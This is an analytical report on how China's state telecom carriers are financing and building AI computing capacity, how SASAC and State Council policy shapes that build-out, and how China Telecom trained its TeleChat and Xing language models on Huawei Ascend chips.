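China Telecom's planned gigawatt campuses would each be about ten times as big as its largest class of site today. Caixin gives no location or completion date for them.

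These campuses are far larger than the carriers' own chip orders require. At two kilowatts per card, including cooling, all 72,640 cards in China Mobile's two big orders would draw about 145 megawatts, a tenth of the 1.5 gigawatts due from the three new sites. Filling seven gigawatts with its own cards would take 3.5 million of them and cost about 2 trillion yuan at current prices. China Mobile must therefore expect to rent space to tenants who bring most of the machines and own the chips in them.

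Chen also said computing capacity would double in each of the next two years. Doubling the mid-2026 total would take another 113 EFLOPS, but the two big orders so far would supply only about 73, even at the faster speed. China Mobile would have to rent or buy more machines. At the September price, 100 billion yuan would buy about 175,000 cards if none of it were spent on buildings and power.

### From 5G to AI

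The carriers are paying for AI partly with money from their mobile networks. They have finished the most expensive stage of building 5G and are cutting that budget, while their customers keep paying monthly bills. China Mobile planned to cut total capital spending by 9.5% in 2026, Caixin reported, and China Unicom planned a cut of nearly 8%. Computing is taking a growing share of these smaller budgets. In the first half of 2026, it accounted for 48% of capital spending at China Telecom and 37% at China Unicom, and China Mobile's spending on its computing network rose 71.3%.

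So far, the AI build-out has mostly replaced other construction, and the carriers have not needed to invest more overall. Keeping overall investment flat will be harder in 2027. If China Mobile's 100 billion yuan covers the same things as the 37.8 billion it planned for computing in 2026, the increase is about 62 billion yuan, or almost a quarter of the three carriers' combined capital spending. Cuts to 5G alone may not free up that much, in which case China Mobile's total spending would have to rise again.

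This would also bring China Mobile much closer to the big internet companies. Alibaba plans to spend an average of 127 billion yuan a year, only about a quarter more than China Mobile plans to spend in 2027.

### Falling profits and rising cash

The carriers are making these commitments while their profits are falling. In the first nine months of 2026, net profit fell 7.9% at China Mobile, nearly 15% at China Telecom and 33.8% at China Unicom. But net cash flow rose at all three, Caixin reported.

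Cash matters more than profit for paying suppliers, but the new machines will reduce profits later. A company pays for a server when it buys it but records the cost as depreciation over the years of use. The autumn orders had therefore not affected the nine-month results. If China Mobile invested 100 billion yuan in equipment and wrote it off over five years, its costs would rise by 20 billion yuan a year. The true figure would be somewhat lower because buildings last longer than chips.

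China Mobile can afford an extra 20 billion yuan of costs. The subsidiary that issued its September tender made a net profit of 100.3 billion yuan in 2025 and held assets of 1.38 trillion yuan, according to Dahua's filing. The extra costs would take about a fifth of that profit, before counting any income from the new machines.

China Telecom's order is large relative to its revenue. The order's ceiling, including tax, equals about a tenth of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, though the contract lasts until the end of 2027. China Unicom has the least room to spend, with the smallest revenue and the steepest fall in profit of the carriers, and it issued none of the autumn's three big supernode tenders.

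All three carriers risk their chips losing value before they earn back their cost. Huawei has brought forward two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, to the first and third quarters of 2027, according to the summary on 中财网. Once those are out, customers may want a discount to use older cards.

### How much the machines earn

Revenue from AI compute is growing quickly from a low base. China Mobile's income from intelligent computing services rose 130.1% in the first half of 2026 to 5.3 billion yuan, but that was only 1% of the company's revenue. Its broader category of computing services, which includes ordinary cloud and data-centre business, grew 14.0% to 52.9 billion yuan, just under 10% of revenue.

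China Telecom also reports a broad and a narrow figure. In the first nine months of 2026, "intelligent" revenue of all kinds was 46.2 billion yuan, or 12.9% of its 359.3 billion yuan in service revenue, according to Caixin. The narrow figure, for intelligent services, had passed 8 billion yuan by the end of October, up more than 70% on a year earlier but still only about 2% of service revenue.

China Mobile's figures allow a rough check on whether income from the machines covers their cost. Its fleet averaged about 103 EFLOPS over the first half of 2026 and brought in 5.3 billion yuan, an annual rate of about 103 million yuan per EFLOPS. At the September price, an EFLOPS of new cards costs 570 million yuan if each card peaks at 1,000 trillion operations a second. Spread over five years, that is 114 million yuan a year before electricity, staff and buildings. If the cards are half as fast,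 the annual cost is 228 million yuan.

At current earnings, new machines would not even cover their purchase cost. This calculation could understate what they would earn, because China Mobile uses part of its fleet for its own services, which bring in no rent, and may book some AI income under other headings. Customers may also pay more for supernodes than for older cards. Even so, the orders make commercial sense only if the carriers earn considerably more from each unit of compute than they do today.

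### Customers or state targets?

The carriers have customers for their AI compute. China Mobile and China Telecom report that more than 90% of their capacity is in use, and China Telecom's revenue from it rose 95% in the first half of 2026. China Mobile's revenue from AI data centres grew almost sixfold. Other organisations are buying similar machines. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank spent about 280 million yuan on Ascend supernodes in November, and the state broadcaster spent about 150 million on an AI system, according to 东方财富网. These orders are tiny compared with the carriers' own, but they suggest that demand does not come only from telecom companies following instructions.

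In September, China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, said the company had signed agreements for more than seven gigawatts of AI data centres, according to 每日经济新闻's *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施 AIDC总签约规模超7GW* (2026). If these are with paying tenants, they would account for roughly all seven planned campuses. But the article does not identify the other parties, and agreements with local governments to build sites would be much weaker evidence of demand.

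Chen Yangfan also said that China Mobile would build "moderately ahead" (适度超前) of need and linked its sites to a national programme that moves computing work to the country's west. China Unicom used the same phrase when it announced its 2026 budget. The phrase is standard in Chinese infrastructure policy and means building before customers ask. A private data-centre landlord may do that too, but would struggle to justify it to shareholders while profits were falling by a third.

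The carriers' choice of chips is weaker evidence of state direction than it may seem. Chen Yangfan wants "secure and controllable" computing, which in practice favours Chinese suppliers, and Guangdong province encourages buyers to put domestic chips first. But American export controls have also made Nvidia's best chips hard to buy legally, so a carrier that cared only about profit might still choose Ascend.

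The carriers are probably expanding because of customer demand, but state targets help explain why they are expanding so fast and at such low returns. The clearest test will be whether they cut orders if demand slows, as a company led by sales would, or keep buying to meet targets and report lower utilisation. China Mobile's spending in 2027 may show whether sales or targets are leading it, since its plan for that year goes well beyond the orders it has placed so far.

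## What has SASAC told central enterprises to do about AI?

SASAC has told central enterprises to build AI computing centres, develop models, share industrial data and use AI in their main businesses. It has repeated this every year since 2024. But press accounts of its main meetings mention no amount of compute that a company must own, no deadline for having it, and no goal of artificial general intelligence. The instruction closest to a national project is for central enterprises to act as "organizers", a word that SASAC has left vague.

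### From one meeting to a yearly campaign

SASAC held its first AI meeting for central enterprises on 19 February 2024. It told them to include AI in their overall planning, concentrate resources in the areas of greatest need and advantage, and build "a number of" computing centres faster (Zhong, 2024, *SOEs' AI push may transform industries*). The meeting was titled "AI赋能 产业焕新" (roughly "AI empowers, industry renews"), according to China Telecom's cloud business.

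SASAC held the second meeting on 19 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, and put more weight on the technology itself. It told companies to master "root technologies", the basic ones that others depend on, and to focus on large language models, according to Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025). It also told them to make AI a priority in their own plans for 2026–30.

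That April, an official in SASAC's planning bureau was more specific, saying the carriers should be deeply involved in building "training grounds" (训练场) and supply compute for training more complex AI models, People's Daily reported. This is the clearest public request for the carriers to support model training, but the official did not say whose models.

SASAC returned to the subject three times in the first five months of 2026. At a 28 January press conference, vice-chairman Pang Xiaogang promised a dedicated AI plan for central enterprises and faster construction of domestic computing clusters (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). On 10 February, SASAC chairman Zhang Yuzhuo addressed the third annual AI meeting (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). In May, vice-chairman Li Zhen announced a new round of "special transformative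 actions" (Ren, 2026, *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts*).

| Event | Compute | Models | Data | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 meeting | Build computing centres faster | Algorithm tools and platforms | Datasets combining text, images and other formats | Support key industries |
| February 2025 meeting | – | "Root technologies" and large language models | – | Uses with strategic value, high returns and public benefit |
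| January 2026 press conference | National computing network and domestic clusters | – | – | Robots, energy and power |
| February 2026 meeting | More investment, coordinated with electricity supply | Core technologies and large language models | Better data governance | Uses close to each company's main business |
| May 2026 announcement | – | Independent innovation in digital technology | – | Smart factories |

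A dash means the press accounts mention nothing specific. Over the two years, the requests became more detailed about the kind of compute, but none of the accounts gives an amount in cards, EFLOPS or yuan that a company has to reach.

The campaign has continued under Cheng Fubo, who had replaced Zhang as head of SASAC by July 2026. That month, SASAC again called for the AI+ special action at a seminar for company heads, according to 证券时报's *国务院国资委：将深入推进央企“AI+”专项行动 加快算力基础设施建设*. SASAC's Party committee repeated the call on 31 July, Yicai reported.

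SASAC mostly measures progress by counting uses of AI, which it calls "scenarios". Central enterprises had more than 500 by March 2025 and more than 1,000 by January 2026. SASAC also picks out uses it wants other companies to copy. It published the first 40 in August 2025 and had about 100, across 20 sectors, by September 2026.

State companies have built more than 100 models for particular industries and collected over 1,000 high-quality datasets, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026). SASAC's open-source platform, the Huanxin ("renewal") community, offers more than 30,000 models, according to *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景* (陈, 2026). That total is a poor measure of research at central enterprises, because an open-source platform can host other people's models.

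Central enterprises had put only six clusters with at least 10,000 cards and Chinese chips into operation by late September, according to Xinhua. This is the figure most relevant to a large training run. The carriers alone report at least eight clusters of that size, so some of theirs may use foreign chips, or SASAC may count more strictly.

### Targets from the State Council

The numbers and deadlines come from the State Council, China's cabinet, which ranks above SASAC. In August 2025, it issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a policy for the whole country. The goal for 2027 is wide use of AI in six fields, including science, industry and government, with a "penetration rate" above 70% for smart devices and AI agents. The target rises to above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy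 and smart society".

These are targets for adoption. The State Council does not define the penetration rate or set a separate target for central enterprises, though a researcher Ren quotes thinks they are the group most likely to approach 70% by 2027. A company could reach that level by giving its staff AI assistants built on someone else's model.

The opinions also cover the supply of AI. The State Council calls for better Chinese chips, breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" cluster technology and a more integrated national computing network. A project to train one very large model would need all of these. But the State Council describes the network as a way to match supply with demand and make compute cheap and easy to use, which sounds more like a utility than a reserve for one customer. It also supports "multi-path technology exploration" for models, so the opinions do not commit the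 country to one design or developer.

The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) in charge of coordinating the initiative overall. SASAC can press its own companies to take part, but it does not run the national programme.

SASAC co-signed a more detailed policy with seven other agencies, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027, the agencies want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical applications. These are national totals. The target of three to five models suggests that officials expect several developers to remain in the market. The agencies encourage central enterprises to experiment with AI and open their operations to it on a large scale, and they want telecom companies to help other industries apply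 it.

Energy policy shows how such a document reaches a company. The NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) covers the use of AI in the energy sector, not the supply of power to data centres. A follow-up notice from the National Energy Administration in 2026 listed 51 valuable uses, such as generating and assessing plans for the power grid. An energy company that needs one of these uses can team up with an AI supplier and apply to run a pilot. The headquarters of each central energy group may nominate up to ten projects. Because the supplier provides the AI, a power company can comply without training a large model itself.

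### The plan for 2026–30

SASAC appears not to have published the dedicated AI plan that Pang promised in January 2026. On 28 September, Pang announced that SASAC had issued a general 2026–30 development plan for central enterprises. Yicai's *央企“十五五”重头戏详解* (2026) describes the general plan at length, including its AI goals, but does not mention a separate AI plan.

SASAC may have merged the AI plan into the general one, may still be drafting it, or may have sent it to companies without publishing it. The Chinese word for "issued" (印发) means that an agency has distributed a document to its recipients, who need not include the public. SASAC issued Document 79 in 2022 without publishing it, so the lack of a published AI plan is poor evidence that companies have received no further instructions.

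The general plan sets out more precise measures than the annual meetings do. It includes 106 actions for developing industries and 80 indicators of physical output, and SASAC is exploring a database of major projects. Pang described a process linking the five-year plan to annual plans, individual projects and evaluation, and spoke of stronger "rigid constraints", according to China National Radio's *国务院国资委：中央企业“十五五”规划已正式印发* (2026). The press accounts do not list the 80 indicators. If SASAC has given each carrier a target in EFLOPS, it could well be among them.

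One target is public. By 2030, the share of central enterprises' value added that comes from strategic emerging industries, a group of sectors the government wants to expand, should rise by another five percentage points. AI can contribute to this, but so can new materials and clean energy.

The instruction to build more compute is also part of a wider construction programme called the "six networks" (六张网), which covers water, electricity, computing, communications, urban underground pipes and logistics. Central enterprises planned to invest about 2 trillion yuan in these networks in 2026, equal to around 40% of their total fixed investment in 2025. SASAC has not given the share for computing, but China Mobile's planned 37.8 billion yuan would be less than 2% of the total.

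Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on 20 July that heard an inspection report on the six networks and called for secure funding, Xinhua reported. The meeting also called for better management and operation of what gets built. SASAC's next step is to connect the computing network more closely with the power grid and the communications network.

Dai Xi, SASAC's planning chief, said at the September briefing that over the five years central enterprises should invest more in computing networks, build more centres with direct connections to green power, keep improving their base models and bring AI into the core stages of industrial production. SASAC also wants construction to be orderly, which fits officials' earlier worries about idle capacity.

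### Why companies listen

A speech at a SASAC meeting is not a law, and a company's board still makes major investment decisions. But SASAC can appoint and dismiss senior managers, a power Geopolitechs lists among the main sources of its influence.

Company heads are also assessed on performance each year. SASAC announced the 2025 results at its July 2026 seminar, alongside separate ratings for boards and for Party work, 证券时报 reported. SASAC also told companies to enforce managers' fixed terms and performance contracts more strictly. An executive who ignores a SASAC priority therefore risks a poor rating if that priority counts towards the assessment.

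SASAC has not published a weight for AI in the scores. The general plan for 2026–30 sets targets for five measures of value: value added, economic value added, value added in strategic emerging industries, brand value and "functional value", which seems to cover a company's service to national goals. AI could improve any of them, but none measures AI alone.

These measures could also conflict for a carrier. Economic value added is roughly a company's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses. If the charge were 5% a year, a cluster costing 10 billion yuan would have to earn 500 million yuan a year in after-tax profit before it added any value. An underused cluster would lower this score even if it helped the company meet a national goal.

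SASAC can soften the conflict. Its 2019 assessment rules, which it may have revised since, allow it to add research spending back to profit for companies that depend heavily on technology. It could then score a company that earned 10 billion yuan after spending 2 billion on research as if it had earned 12 billion. This makes it safer for managers to pay for training a model. It protects them less when they buy a cluster to rent out, because that spending is mostly investment in equipment, not research.

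In June 2025, Li Zhen said that SASAC would use longer assessment periods for innovation and could set a "loss exemption period" for companies or projects in emerging industries, Huanqiu reported. An exemption would let a new AI business lose money for a few years without harming its managers' scores. In its AI+ opinions, the State Council also calls for better evaluation of state capital invested in AI and more tolerance of failed trials, but it gives no formula for either.

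SASAC also has some control over what central enterprises invest in. Under its 2017 rules, they send it their annual investment plans, and it keeps a list of projects that they may not pursue or must submit for review. This power is more useful for blocking projects than for starting them. Computing centres are close to the carriers' main business, so a carrier's project should pass more easily than a large computing cluster at a steel company.

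The safest course for a carrier's chairman is probably to build more compute, buy Chinese chips and find industrial customers, because these choices meet SASAC's requests and can bring in revenue. Handing a large cluster to a training project that pays little would lower the carrier's score on the profit measures, so SASAC would probably have to promise an exemption first.

### AI outside the telecom companies

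Most central enterprises have responded by applying AI to work they already do. Some have built specialised models, but the public examples do not suggest that they own nearly as much AI computing hardware as the carriers.

State Grid, the largest electricity network company, has 1.31 million kilometres of power lines at 110 kilovolts or above, many of them in mountains. It uses nearly 40,000 drones to photograph them and software to recognise faults in the pictures. People's Daily reported in 2025 that the system inspects 10 million pylons a year and has cut the number that workers climb by 40%. These accounts do not identify the chips State Grid uses or include the size of its AI fleet. The company plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan in fixed assets between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Part of that will go to digital and AI infrastructure, but most will presumably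 go to power lines and substations.

China Southern Power Grid uses AI to forecast electricity demand for the next ten days. On 22 March 2025, its system predicted tight evening supply in Guangdong and a large surplus of renewable power in Yunnan, where available generation was up 73 million kilowatt-hours from the day before. Operators used the forecast to send more clean power east.

CRRC, which makes trains, has trained a more ambitious model on more than 20 years of its own data. The model predicts how air flows around a high-speed train. Engineers have to test many versions of the nose and other parts, and a conventional simulation takes about 24 hours. The model takes about ten seconds on a single AI chip and is about as accurate, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025).

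That is over 8,000 times faster than a 24-hour simulation, but the newspaper reports an overall efficiency gain of just over 30 times, presumably because other steps now take up most of the time. CRRC describes the software as fully under its own control but does not identify the chip. Chen reported that CRRC also worked with China Telecom on a broader model for rail equipment, which made CRRC's production lines 15% more flexible. A carrier can supply a partner such as CRRC with both compute and AI engineers.

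China Railway Construction is a clearer case of a company running its own AI computing centre. The centre uses domestic hardware, and the company uses it for tunnelling. The tunnelling system has eight functions, including choosing equipment and diagnosing problems with the boring machine, and more than 20 projects have used it. Economic Daily does not give the centre's capacity.

Other companies have large language models under their own brands. China National Petroleum has one called Kunlun, and China Electronics, a state technology group, has a finance model called Yuanqi, according to 文 (2025) in *央企深入推进“AI+”专项行动,助力国家智算基础设施建设和产业升级*. Companies with their own brands may also use technology from other developers. In early 2025, several energy companies, including China National Petroleum's listed arm, PetroChina, installed DeepSeek on private systems and combined it with their own models,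 as Li (2025) reported in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models*.

Global Times reported that more than 20 central enterprises, including Sinopec, China General Nuclear Power and the carmaker Dongfeng, had adopted DeepSeek by late February 2025. They did so within weeks, around the time SASAC was telling them to focus on large language models. For companies that wanted a capable model quickly, using a private lab's free model was more useful than waiting for a state-owned developer to build one.

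The financial gains from individual uses can be modest. The steelmaker Baowu uses AI to control a furnace from mixing the ingredients to removing the slag, and SASAC presents this as a model for others. The system earns or saves Baowu tens of millions of yuan a year. Even 100 million yuan would buy only about 175 of the cards in China Mobile's September order.

SASAC's campaign has made AI a subject for senior managers. CECEP, an energy-conservation and environmental group, reported that its chairman and leadership team planned the company's work at a special AI meeting in November 2025 (CECEP, 2025). A group like this can contribute data and problems to solve, but there is little sign that it could contribute a large computing cluster.

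### General AI or industrial AI?

SASAC's public instructions are mainly about industrial AI. It repeatedly asks for applications in energy, manufacturing and transport, and for compute to support them. It also asks for better models, but less specifically. In August 2025, Li Zhen called for "parallel efforts in both technology catch-up and application leadership", which is a different goal from building the world's most capable model.

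There is some evidence of wider ambitions. The planning official who in April 2025 asked the carriers to support more complex models also wanted central enterprises' own models to get better at complex reasoning and at handling several kinds of data, which frontier labs are working on too. But in the same sentence, the official asked for small, cheap models, which matter more to a factory than to a lab trying to build AGI.

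In October 2024, SASAC opened an AI training programme for executives with a lecture by Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, Geopolitechs reported. Executives from China Telecom and China Mobile also spoke. Inviting Zhu is weak evidence of SASAC's policy on AGI, and Zhang's remarks at the event were about learning AI, finding uses for it, training staff and managing its risks.

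In September 2026, SASAC said it would push central enterprises to take on a group of "national-level, landmark" science and technology tasks during 2026–30, according to CCTV News. CCTV's report does not list the tasks. A frontier AI project would fit the description, but so would a new aircraft engine or a fusion reactor. If SASAC has assigned an AI task, the task's name and budget would reveal far more than speeches about the AI+ special action.

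### What would an "organizer" organise?

At the February 2026 meeting, Zhang told central enterprises to provide computing infrastructure, promote AI across the economy and act as "organizers of systematic industrial layouts". A company can do the first two by selling compute and software. The third implies some responsibility for what other companies do, so it is the best evidence in SASAC's public statements for a role beyond ordinary business.

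The February 2026 speech repeated earlier wording. GMT8 Press' *State-owned enterprises will further promote the "AI+" special action with greater intensity* (2026) reports that Pang had used the same formula two weeks earlier, and 文 reported all three roles in March 2025. Zhang had asked central enterprises to become AI "pioneers and organizers" at the October 2024 training programme. The speech therefore may not mark a sudden move towards a national project.

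That same month, central enterprises formed a consortium for embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines) under SASAC's guidance. Private companies, universities and research institutes joined them, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Central SOEs Launch Embodied Intelligence Consortium* (2026). The members' priorities include valuable uses, good datasets and core technologies. SASAC also wants central enterprises to set up "AI+ industrial communities" and act as "chain leaders" (链长), large companies that coordinate their suppliers and customers.

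A consortium like this could be used to develop a frontier model by bringing together carriers that have compute and private labs that know how to train one, without SASAC having to merge any companies. But the robotics consortium's known tasks are much more ordinary, and members do not have to give up their machines to join a consortium.

The Chinese phrase "产业体系化布局" also suggests industrial planning. It refers to arranging the parts of an industry into a system, for example by deciding who develops which technology and where to build. In September, Pang described central enterprises as operators, service providers and system integrators in the six networks, working with "all kinds of companies" and sharing the results. A carrier could do all of this on commercial terms.

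SASAC has not said which companies an organizer may direct, whether private labs have to cooperate, or whether an organizer could reserve another company's chips. It also hasn't said who would choose a shared project or who would pay for it. As an "organizer," China Mobile therefore has a reason to propose a joint project but no clear authority to claim China Telecom's clusters for it.

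## How good are the carriers' own models, and how were they trained on Chinese chips?

China Telecom has been training large language models on clusters of about 8,000 Huawei chips since 2024. Its latest model, released in November 2026, scores close to the lighter models from DeepSeek and Zhipu on one independent Chinese test. Its training runs are much smaller than those the biggest American sites can support. Huawei's engineers have helped with much of the work. China Mobile and China Unicom have far less public detail available about how they train their models.

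### From Nvidia chips to Ascend

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The amount of computing this takes depends mainly on the number of parameters and tokens.

China Telecom trained its first TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100 chips and about 3 trillion tokens. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the company then moved to a Shanghai computing centre with up to 8,000 Ascend chips. It trained TeleChat2, which has 115 billion parameters, there on 10 trillion tokens. The engineers started from random parameters, so TeleChat2 is China Telecom's own model rather than an adaptation of another lab's.

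China Telecom announced TeleChat2 and a one-trillion-parameter model in 2024. It said both were trained entirely on Chinese chips but did not reveal which chips it used for the larger one, according to Jiang's *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters*.

The next generation, TeleChat3, used a different design called mixture of experts. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store a lot of knowledge while doing relatively little arithmetic per token. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes, the largest of which has 1.119 trillion parameters and was trained on 8,192 devices.

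China Telecom named the fourth generation Xing 4. It released a 29-billion-parameter version in September 2026 and a much larger one, Xing4.1-Preview, on 22 November. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model was trained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards and that a trillion-parameter version is now in training. The cards are in Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 supernodes, according to a Huawei statement in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

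| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Ascend cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2 | 115 billion | 115 billion | Up to 8,000 |
| TeleChat3, smallest version with experts | 105 billion | 4.7 billion | Not stated |
| TeleChat3, largest version | 1,119 billion | About 36 billion (estimate) | 8,192 |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 |

The number of cards in China Telecom's largest published runs has barely changed since TeleChat2, so its improvements have had to come from newer chips, better software and different model designs.

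### How much of the peak speed is useful?

Wang and colleagues measured TeleChat2's MFU, the share of peak arithmetic that goes into useful training work, in four set-ups.

| Cards | Length of each training example | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8,000 tokens | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8,000 tokens | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8,000 tokens | 34.1% |
| 4,096 | 128,000 tokens | 34.5% |

The largest set-up has 12 times as many cards as the smallest and does about 11.3 times as much useful work. That loss is small, given that each extra card adds to the communication within the cluster. For comparison, Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024. By this measure, China Telecom used its chips somewhat less efficiently than Meta did, but the difference is too small to explain why its models lagged.

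These results may not carry over to newer models. In one test, Hu and colleagues trained the 285-billion-parameter Xing model on 1,024 Ascend chips. A training step processed 16 examples of 262,144 tokens each and took 31.8 seconds, or about 129 tokens per chip per second. By the usual rule for estimating training work (explained in the compute calculation below), each chip did only about 13 trillion useful operations a second. TeleChat2's cards probably did around 100 trillion each.

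The comparison exaggerates the decline. The rule leaves out most of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other, and examples this long need a lot of it. Developers usually do most of their training on shorter examples, and the team made the software faster after this test. Still, TeleChat2's 34% may not hold for China Telecom's newest models.

### Waiting in the pipeline

A large model does not fit in the memory of one card, so engineers have to divide it across several cards. One method is pipeline training, in which the first group of cards holds the model's first layers, the next group holds the next layers, and so on. Each group passes its results to the next.

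The last group is idle until the first piece of text reaches it. Groups wait again later in each step, when the corrections travel back through the model. If there are *p* groups and the text arrives in *m* small batches, the cards are idle for (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1) of the time. Hu and colleagues give the example of four groups and eight batches, where the idle share is 3/11, or about 27%.

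Keeping the cards busy was harder with TeleChat2. The engineers ran 64 copies of the model side by side on 4,096 cards, with each copy divided into eight groups. The copies shared 512 examples per step, so each received eight. If every example counts as one small batch, the formula gives 7/15, so the cards would have been idle almost half the time.

More examples per step would have reduced the waiting. But a model can learn worse if it sees too much text between updates, so the team kept each step to about 4 million tokens on this cluster and gave each group two separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block. Text then moves to the next group after half as much work, which shortens the waits at the start and end of each step. On 6,144 cards, the team used three slices per group. This method requires more communication, but MFU stayed at about 34%.

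For Xing, the team dropped the pipeline and spread each layer's parameters across cards in the same supernode. The cards collect a layer's parameters just before they need them and discard the copies afterwards. This creates a lot of traffic, but the fast links inside a supernode can handle it. Only combined updates cross the slower links between supernodes.

In the 1,024-chip test, a training step took 36.4 seconds with an ordinary pipeline, 34.2 seconds with two slices per group and 31.8 seconds without a pipeline. Removing the pipeline made training about 14% faster. 智东西 reports that saving five seconds a step saves millions of card-hours over a long run on a 10,000-card cluster, but this is an extrapolation from the five seconds measured on the smaller cluster.

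The method also depends on supernodes, so a carrier with the same number of cards in ordinary servers could not expect the same gain. The new supernode orders therefore matter for more than their total computing power.

### When two kinds of chip give different answers

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Chips from different makers may also approximate functions such as exponentials differently. Training repeats these operations so often that the small differences can grow until a model trains well on one chip but not on the other.

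China Telecom faced this when it moved its training code to Ascend. Liu and colleagues describe checking each basic operation against a more precise calculation on an ordinary processor, with larger errors allowed for operations that add up more numbers. For 32-bit arithmetic, the suggested error limit rises from 0.0001 for fewer than 2,000 additions to 0.008 for 200,000.

A whole model can still train incorrectly even if these checks pass, so the team next runs the same tiny model on one device of each type, with the same data and starting parameters. If the results match, the team adds devices and makes the model bigger until a difference appears. They then compare intermediate results on the two systems to find where the difference began.

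The engineers needed this procedure before a training run on thousands of devices. The model's error changed differently during training on two types of hardware, even though the first prediction matched. They concluded that the models made predictions the same way but learned from them differently. They traced the problem to weight decay, a rule that slightly shrinks parameters during training to keep them from growing too large, which the two software frameworks applied inconsistently.

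This was a software error, so better chips would not have prevented it. It shows why a carrier can't simply take code written for Nvidia chips and start a months-long run on Ascend. Differences like these would cause even more trouble in a run that mixed several makers' chips.

### Chips that went to sleep

Some of the biggest losses in throughput had little to do with the models. Ascend chips save electricity by slowing down when they appear idle. The chips detect idleness partly from how long each operation takes, and a model with many experts runs many very short operations, so the chips slowed down during training. When the team changed the threshold in the firmware, the software built into the chips, throughput on 4,096 devices rose by 25 to 30%, according to Liu and colleagues.

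That gain is larger than the one from removing the pipeline. It was possible because the people training the model could change how the chip behaved, which would be difficult without the manufacturer's help.

The ordinary processors in each server caused delays too. They prepare data and send instructions to the AI chips, but also run monitoring and other background tasks. If one processor is late, thousands of chips may have to wait. The Xing team reserved some processor cores for training and moved background work to others. This raised throughput by 1 to 2% on 512 cards and by 5 to 10% on 8,192.

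A problem that hardly matters on a small cluster can therefore waste the equivalent of hundreds of cards on a large one. If China Telecom moves from 8,192 cards to 50,000 or more, it will probably find new problems of this kind.

### Hardware failures

Wang and colleagues counted 184 hardware faults during TeleChat2's training. Few of them involved the parts of the AI chips that do the arithmetic.

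| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Optical modules, which connect machines by fibre | 36 |
| High-bandwidth memory beside the AI chip | 33 |
| Other memory | 14 |
| Data-processing units | 14 |
| AI cores and whole AI processors | 8 |
| Other named parts and overheating | 22 |
| Unspecified | 57 |

When a card fails, the rest usually have to stop because they need its results. Engineers replace the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. To reduce the time lost, the team improved how it saves and loads these copies, inspected the most fragile parts more often and set stricter rules for replacing them.

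The cluster's weekly uptime stayed above 99%, and the longest uninterrupted session lasted 12 days. The average time between failures was four days for what the report calls core cluster hardware. That average must exclude many of the 184 faults, since 184 failures four days apart would take about two years. The team admitted that it lacked good tools for diagnosing faults and that error codes were hard to interpret.

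Despite the experience with TeleChat2, the next big cluster, for Xing, was available only 81.8% of the time at first, 智东西 reports, a loss of more than four hours a day. China Telecom and Huawei found over 150 hidden problems before handing it over and eventually raised availability to 99.1%.

The companies involved supplied all these figures, but the finished models are good evidence that the clusters can work for long periods. The poor start at Xing's cluster suggests that tens of thousands of newly delivered cards for a possible national project would not be ready for a major run as soon as they were switched on.

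### How much computing went into TeleChat2?

Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token. Two of these are for making a prediction, and the other four are for working out how to improve it. For TeleChat2, this gives:

6 × 115 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The duration depends on the cards' speed. An Ascend 910B, the generation before the 910C, is often said to have a peak speed of about 320 trillion FP16 operations a second. At that peak and an MFU of 34.1%, a cluster of 6,144 cards would need about 120 days.

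A lower speed is possible. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a China Mobile centre in which nearly 4,000 cards, most of them foreign, supplied one EFLOPS, or about 250 trillion operations per second per card. At that speed, training TeleChat2 would have taken around 150 days, compared with 76 days on cards that peaked at 500 trillion. China Telecom may also have used different numbers of cards at different stages, so three to five months is a reasonable estimate.

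TeleChat2 used a lot of compute by the standards of Chinese labs at the time. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of TeleChat2's total. Yet in Wang and colleagues' own comparison on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2 and TeleChat2 scored 72.0. DeepSeek probably had a better model design, better data or better training after the initial stage, since a shortage of chips does not explain the gap.

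China Telecom's next models, the TeleChat3 series, took less compute to train. The smallest mixture-of-experts model in the series uses 4.7 billion parameters per token, and RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* reports that training used 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 4.2 × 10²³ operations, a sixteenth of TeleChat2's total.

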